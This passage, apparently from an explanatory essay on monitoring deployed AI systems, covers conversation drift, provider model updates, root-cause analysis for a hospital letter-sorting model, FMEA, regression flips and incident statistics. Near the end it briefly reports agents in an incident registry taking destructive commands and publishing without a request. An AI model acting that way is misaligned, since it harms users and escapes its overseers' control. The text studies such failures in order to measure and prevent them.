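| Stability: similarity of the reasoning in repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: lack of contradiction between successive steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: agreement of repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Stability rose while the model became almost always wrong. Coherence and consistency fell, but much less than accuracy and mostly later. In a replay of an earlier experiment with short mathematics problems, both stability and coherence rose as accuracy fell. This is probably because a model with the wrong number of crates in its notes can reason smoothly from that number, and does so every time. Someone who watched only these scores might have thought the system was improving.

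Harder questions did not cause the collapse, since three models were right only 10% to 14% of the time after turn 20 even when the questions stayed easy. They were right 82% to 86% of the time when each request contained a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation. Keeping the state in a database is therefore a better remedy here than any of the alarms Şenol tested.

The alarms also had too little data. With 20 answers from one conversation and a normal accuracy of 80%, a single test at the 5% level can reliably detect only a fall of about 24 percentage points or more. Pooling the same 20 turns from 18 conversations reduces this threshold to about 5 points. Testing 67 times with the same overall chance of a false alarm raises the two thresholds to 38 and 9 points. Accuracy also began to fall in the first few turns, so the period that should have served as a normal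 baseline already included part of the failure.

These results come from small or older models on bookkeeping tasks, and only GPT-4o-mini had complete data on repeated answers. Even the hardest questions were too easy for the test design to work on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Stronger models may stay reliable for longer, but a firm should check any quality score against real answers from its own system before relying on that score.

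### Failing groups behind a steady average

A small group has little effect on a monitoring chart, just as it has little effect on a test score. Suppose one of the hospital's 40 practices installs new software that garbles its letters, and the model's accuracy on those letters falls from 92% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a monthly sample of 200 letters.

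One of the defects that Nesen and colleagues found was of this kind. An error in a statistical calculation had spoiled the recommendations for rarely bought products in a few categories. These products had little traffic, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in overall clicks and sales. The monitor samples popular products more often but always includes some rare ones, and the low scores were concentrated in the affected categories.

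A change can also help one group and harm another. When Target's engineers revised the instructions for the judge, its precision on related products rose from 67% to 76%, but on substitute products the share of bad recommendations it caught fell from 63% to 32%. A single accuracy figure would have combined these results.

In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) warn that monitoring the ranking of a model's most influential features instead of its errors can miss harm to particular groups. In their experiments, mostly with artificial noise in the data, false positives rose for legally protected groups while the ranking stayed the same. Counting false positives by group would have revealed the harm, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

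The hospital can keep a separate chart for each practice, but it would then detect problems more slowly and have more chances of a false alarm. A sample of 200 letters a month contains about five from each practice. Forty monthly tests at the 5% level would give two false alarms a month. If the hospital instead waits until it has 20 letters from a practice and raises the alarm when seven or more are wrong, it has a 75% chance of catching the fall to 60%. False alarms would then occur about once in 13 years across all 40 practices. Collecting 20 letters takes four months, so consultants would have to read more letters to find the problem sooner. They can start with practices that have just changed their software or form.

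### When a provider changes the model

Many organisations use a language model over the internet and do not control when it changes. Bajaj lists an unannounced update by the provider as a separate type of failure. Target faces this risk twice, because the judge that monitors its recommendations is also someone else's model. A lower score could result from worse recommendations or a stricter judge.

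The operator can tell these apart by keeping a fixed set of old recommendations and having the judge rescore them periodically. If the scores of the old recommendations change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while the scores of new ones fall, the recommendations have probably got worse. Nesen and colleagues intend their drift alarms to complement this kind of check.

A hospital that uses a hosted model to sort letters can do the same with its fixed reference letters. If it submits the same 300 every week, it can compare the results letter by letter, which makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the model gets 276 letters right one week and 266 the next. If these were two separate samples of 300, the difference could easily be chance. But if the letters are the same, and 12 went from right to wrong while only 2 went from wrong to right, chance is a poor explanation. Random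 variation between runs would move letters in both directions about equally often, so a split at least this uneven among 14 letters would have a probability of about 1.3%.

Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model. This prevents most unexpected changes until the provider retires that version. Requesting a dated version does not cover the software that runs the model, which was the source of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025. The hospital should therefore continue the weekly test and record the version, instructions and settings with every output, so that it can later match a change in results to a date.

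Instructions and thresholds also need retesting with each new model version, because they may suit only the old one. When Target's engineers gave GPT-5 the instructions they had adjusted for o3, its discrimination fell from 0.84 to 0.53, close to chance. A customer using those instructions who was switched automatically to GPT-5 would have had a nearly useless judge.

If the provider announces a change in advance, the hospital can keep sorting letters with the old version for a few weeks while running the new one on the same letters. To learn which version makes fewer mistakes, consultants need to read only the letters that the two versions put in different queues. They should also read a small random sample of the rest, because both versions can put a letter in the same wrong queue.

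## Finding the cause and checking that the repair worked

An alarm shows that results have changed but usually not why. If the hospital retrains its model when the fault is a broken scanner, it loses weeks while patients stay in the wrong queue. Staff can avoid this by ruling out causes in a fixed order, starting with the quickest test.

### Four steps for one wrong referral

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to sort letters, and the model has put a letter about a man with numb legs in the routine queue. His daughter translated for him at the general practice. Two consultants mark the letter urgent.

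Staff first record what happened by saving the scanned pages, the text that reached the model, the model's version, instructions and settings, its answer, and any changes a reviewer made. If they save only the letter and the supplier replaces the model the next day, they cannot reproduce the error.

In the second step, staff submit the saved text to the same system 20 times, spread over a day because server load can alter answers. All 20 answers are "routine". If the model gave that answer only half the time, the chance of 20 in a row would be about one in a million, so the error was not due to chance. If the model had answered "routine" only twice, the error would have been largely random, and taking the majority of several answers would probably have prevented it.

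The third step is to replay the case on a reference installation, a separate copy of the whole system on other hardware, with software versions that passed the hospital's tests. It comes after the second step because that step shows how many runs the comparison needs. Staff start from the paper letter so that the replay includes scanning. Again all 20 answers are "routine", which makes a glitch unlikely unless both copies share it. If the two installations had differed, engineers could have looked for the cause by swapping half the suspect components at a time. This method finds one faulty part among 16 in four rounds, but it can mislead if two parts are faulty.

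The fourth step is to compare groups and dates. Consultants have re-read 300 other urgent letters since launch. The model missed 5 of the 30 that relied on a relative's translation and 1 of the remaining 270. The five misses are spread over the whole year, which suggests a gap in the training data rather than drift. Five misses are too few to rule out a rising error rate, so staff also check the training collection and find only four urgent letters that relied on a relative's translation. If the errors had clustered after a particular date, staff would have looked for a new form, guideline or software version.

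### A letter with two causes

The first fault that staff find may not be the only one. Suppose another urgent letter went to the routine queue, and the replay shows that the live scanner dropped its second page. The hospital also has a retrained model ready to test. It runs every combination 20 times:

| Text the model receives | "Urgent" from the current model | "Urgent" from the retrained model |
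|---|---|---|
| First page only | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Both pages | 8 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

If the hospital fixed only the scanner, the letter would still go to the wrong queue more than half the time. Retraining the model without fixing the scanner would change almost nothing, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the new model was no better. Staff should therefore rerun a failed case after each repair and keep looking for other causes if it still fails.

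### Listing failures before release

Engineers can do part of this work before anything goes wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system could fail and decide which to guard against. The US Department of Defense published a procedure for FMEA in 1980. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that applies the method to machine-learning development.

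*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives six steps. The team lists the system's functions, identifies how each could fail, looks for causes, traces the effects on the part and on the whole system, scores the risk and proposes remedies. As *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* explains, the team scores severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10, then multiplies them:

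risk priority number = S × O × D.

The hospital might fill in one row for each source of error. The scores here are invented:

| Source | Failure mode | Cause | S, O, D | Priority number | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Urgent letters that rely on a relative's translation go to the routine queue | Too few examples | 9, 5, 8 | 360 | Collect and label more; report results for this group |
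| Glitch | The model never receives the second page | Scanner takes two sheets at once | 9, 3, 7 | 189 | Compare page counts; run reference letters daily |
| Outputs that are only probable | A vague letter about a serious illness goes to the routine queue | The text fits both a mild and a serious illness | 9, 6, 9 | 486 | Lower the threshold; have a nurse telephone the patient |

All three rows have the same severity because an urgent patient waits too long in each case. If comparing page counts reduces the glitch's detection score from 7 to 2, its priority number falls from 189 to 54.

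Multiplying the scores for severity, occurrence and detection can make a rare catastrophe look tolerable, as an expected loss can. Scores of 10, 2 and 2 give 40, while scores of 4, 4 and 4 give 64. A team can prevent this by requiring a control for every failure with a severity of 9 or 10. The occurrence scale can also be too coarse for learned systems. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, so a model that fails on 6% of cases may get the same score as one that fails on 60%. In one of the paper's examples, software that finds lesions in cancer patients' scans scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection. The product is 240, and the largest factor is the difficulty of noticing the error.

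The list of failure modes also needs revision. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes how a radiotherapy team that uses AI to adapt treatments redid its risk analysis after a year of clinical use. Nine oncologists, physicists and therapists met with a moderator seven times, for about an hour each time. They added failure modes from recorded irregularities, their own experience and published studies. They also adjusted the scoring scale, so a different score in the second analysis doesn't necessarily mean that the risk changed.

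### Recording failures and corrections afterwards

After release, engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Each time someone reports a failure, staff find the cause, make a repair, check whether such failures become rarer, and add anything new to the FMEA. Pan and colleagues would count retraining, a stricter policy or narrower permissions as repairs, and compare the failure record before and after each one. They would treat every change that a self-improving system makes to itself the same way, and give it a version number and independent tests.

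Comparing failures before and after a repair requires the same number of cases in each period, or an adjustment for the difference. Suppose the hospital had 6 failures in 600 urgent letters before a repair and 1 in 600 afterwards. If the repair did nothing, each of the seven failures was equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of one or none in the second is 8/128, or about 6%. That is encouraging but does not quite meet the usual 5% standard.

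The test is also too easy to pass if an unusually bad month prompted the repair, because an ordinary month would probably have followed anyway. The hospital should leave that bad month out of the "before" count, or start the new system at half its practices and compare the two halves over the same weeks.

### Repairs that break cases which used to work

Retraining changes parameters that affect many kinds of letter at once. Suppose it gives more weight to numb legs and lowers the starting score for every letter by 0.3 to keep the overall share of urgent letters right. A letter about chest pain with a total of −2.8 used to score 0.057, above the hospital's threshold of 0.05. Its total is now −3.1 and its score is 0.043, so it goes to the routine queue although nothing about chest pain has changed.

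A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures the share of all test cases that are negative flips. If the old model sorts 9,200 of 10,000 letters correctly and the new one fixes 500 errors but introduces 300, accuracy rises from 92% to 94% and the negative flip rate is 3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate. In this example the result is 50%, because the update introduced 300 of the new model's 600 errors.

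*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports many negative flips even after retraining on old and new data together. Adding categories increases the risk of these flips, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), so a hospital that adds a fourth queue should expect some letters to move between the first three.

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. In five pairs, the new version's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. But on one set of 500 programming tasks, the older versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer recorded as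 correct, while its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Each model answered only once, so some flips may be random. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each of 2,000 questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, the net result of reliable gains on 306 questions and reliable losses on 254. Cacioli notes that randomly swapping the version labels could produce that many losses. But the swap appears to keep the same 560 changed questions and randomise only the direction of each change. It therefore tests whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the losses are real. On half of the changed questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least nine, which random variation can hardly explain. Losses outnumbered gains in only one of the four subjects, law, so a law firm could have been worse off with the model that was more accurate overall.

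Sending the broken cases to the old model requires identifying them in advance. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on one set of multiple-choice questions, with discrimination of 0.74 to 0.84. On one set of programming tasks, it predicted them about as well as chance, at 0.44 to 0.64. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version, only one of three trials showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ in larger ones. Testers can use the same comparison on any model they can query in both versions.

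### Which tests to repeat

The letter that failed belongs in the new test set, but passing it is weak evidence if developers also trained on it. The hospital needs fresh letters of the same kind, as well as letters that the old system sorted correctly. The rest depends on the repair:

| Repair | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model or new version | Case-by-case comparison with the old model; results by group and at a new site; threshold and confidence; repeated runs; planted errors for reviewers |
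| New threshold | Missed letters and false alarms on fresh data; reviewers' workload |
| Mended scanner or data feed | Reference letters, input checks and fault injection; the model too, if it learned from the faulty data |

A model trained only on first pages needs another test after the scanner is repaired, because it has not seen complete letters before. To show that a new model missorts fewer than 1 in 200 of the urgent letters that the old one sorted correctly, the hospital again needs to test it on about 600 such letters and find no errors.

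### Measuring improvement in self-driving cars

Reliability growth is a fall in failures per unit of exposure as engineers remove faults. Pan and colleagues looked for it in the Californian disengagement records from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company they fitted

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where α sets the starting rate and β the trend. A β of −0.072 multiplies the rate by exp(−0.072), or 0.93, each month, a fall of 7%. The 95% ranges below follow from the published estimates and standard errors:

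| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Fitted monthly change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

In the simplest model of such counts, the Poisson distribution, events occur independently and the variance of the counts equals their mean. Under this model, Waymo's β of −0.021 has a standard error of 0.011, which puts it 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts around the fitted trend was 2.03 times what the model predicts. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which gives 0.016. The estimate is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

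Pony AI's counts varied even more, but its fitted trend was so steep that it remained 3.5 standard errors below zero. Cruise's counts varied about as much as expected, and its trend was six standard errors below zero.

Waymo may still have improved, since its range includes a fall of 5% a month. Pan and colleagues recommend that it keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The records show a fall in disengagements for Cruise and Pony AI, but the cause is less clear. Better software could explain it, but so could easier routes, changes in the fleet or drivers who took over less readily. Adjusting the standard error allows for extra variation but doesn't explain it, and monthly totals hide differences between cars. An earlier analysis, described in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024), used each car's daily mileage and let the failure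 rate follow a flexible curve. According to Pan and colleagues, it also found reliability growth for some companies. The records end in 2019, so they illustrate the method but don't show how these companies' cars perform now.

### Why incident collections don't give failure rates

The calculation was possible because the companies reported miles as well as disengagements. Most public collections of AI incidents contain only the failures. The number of reports one should expect is

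failure rate × exposure × share of failures reported.

If reports double, systems may have become less reliable, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention. Nobody can tell which without measuring usage and press attention. Severity figures are misleading too, because they also depend on what gets reported. Hong and colleagues found 72 reliability-related cases in an incident database in 2021, and 29 of them involved death or injury. Few people report harmless failures, so this 40% can't be taken as the share of all AI failures that hurt someone.

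Official crash data can have the same gap. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles but warns that companies need not submit the number of vehicles they operate or the distance driven. The IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute, has asked NHTSA to require standard mileage reports. A 2026 Federal Register notice describes lighter rules under which companies no longer file a report for a month without crashes. This saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell a month without crashes from a missing report.

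The same problem affects agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records published from 2022 to September 2026. Where a generative system itself took the action, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. Reports of security flaws and research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. The difference in harm therefore depends heavily on who published what, and Kumar and colleagues rightly refuse to estimate failure rates from it. Their employer also sells security products for agents, which is another reason not to use the counts as a measure of danger.

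The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and unrequested publication. InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, tests only attacks. A company preparing an FMEA for its agent could take failure modes from those 92 records and use its own logs to estimate how often each occurs.

Public records rarely contain enough detail to show which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the source has no information on how the controls performed, and the registry doesn't record the agent's level of tool access for any of them. Pan and colleagues want logs that connect each task to the system's configuration and exposure, the information and tools it used, changes to its memory, permission checks, human interventions, effects outside the system, recovery, severity and any later repair. Companies can protect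 private content as long as they keep enough detail to reconstruct the event.

A company also has to count the tasks that went well. If its agents wrongly delete data three times in 60,000 tool calls, the estimated rate is 1 in 20,000 calls. If the failures are independent, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 7,700. If it had saved records of only the three failures, it could not calculate either figure.
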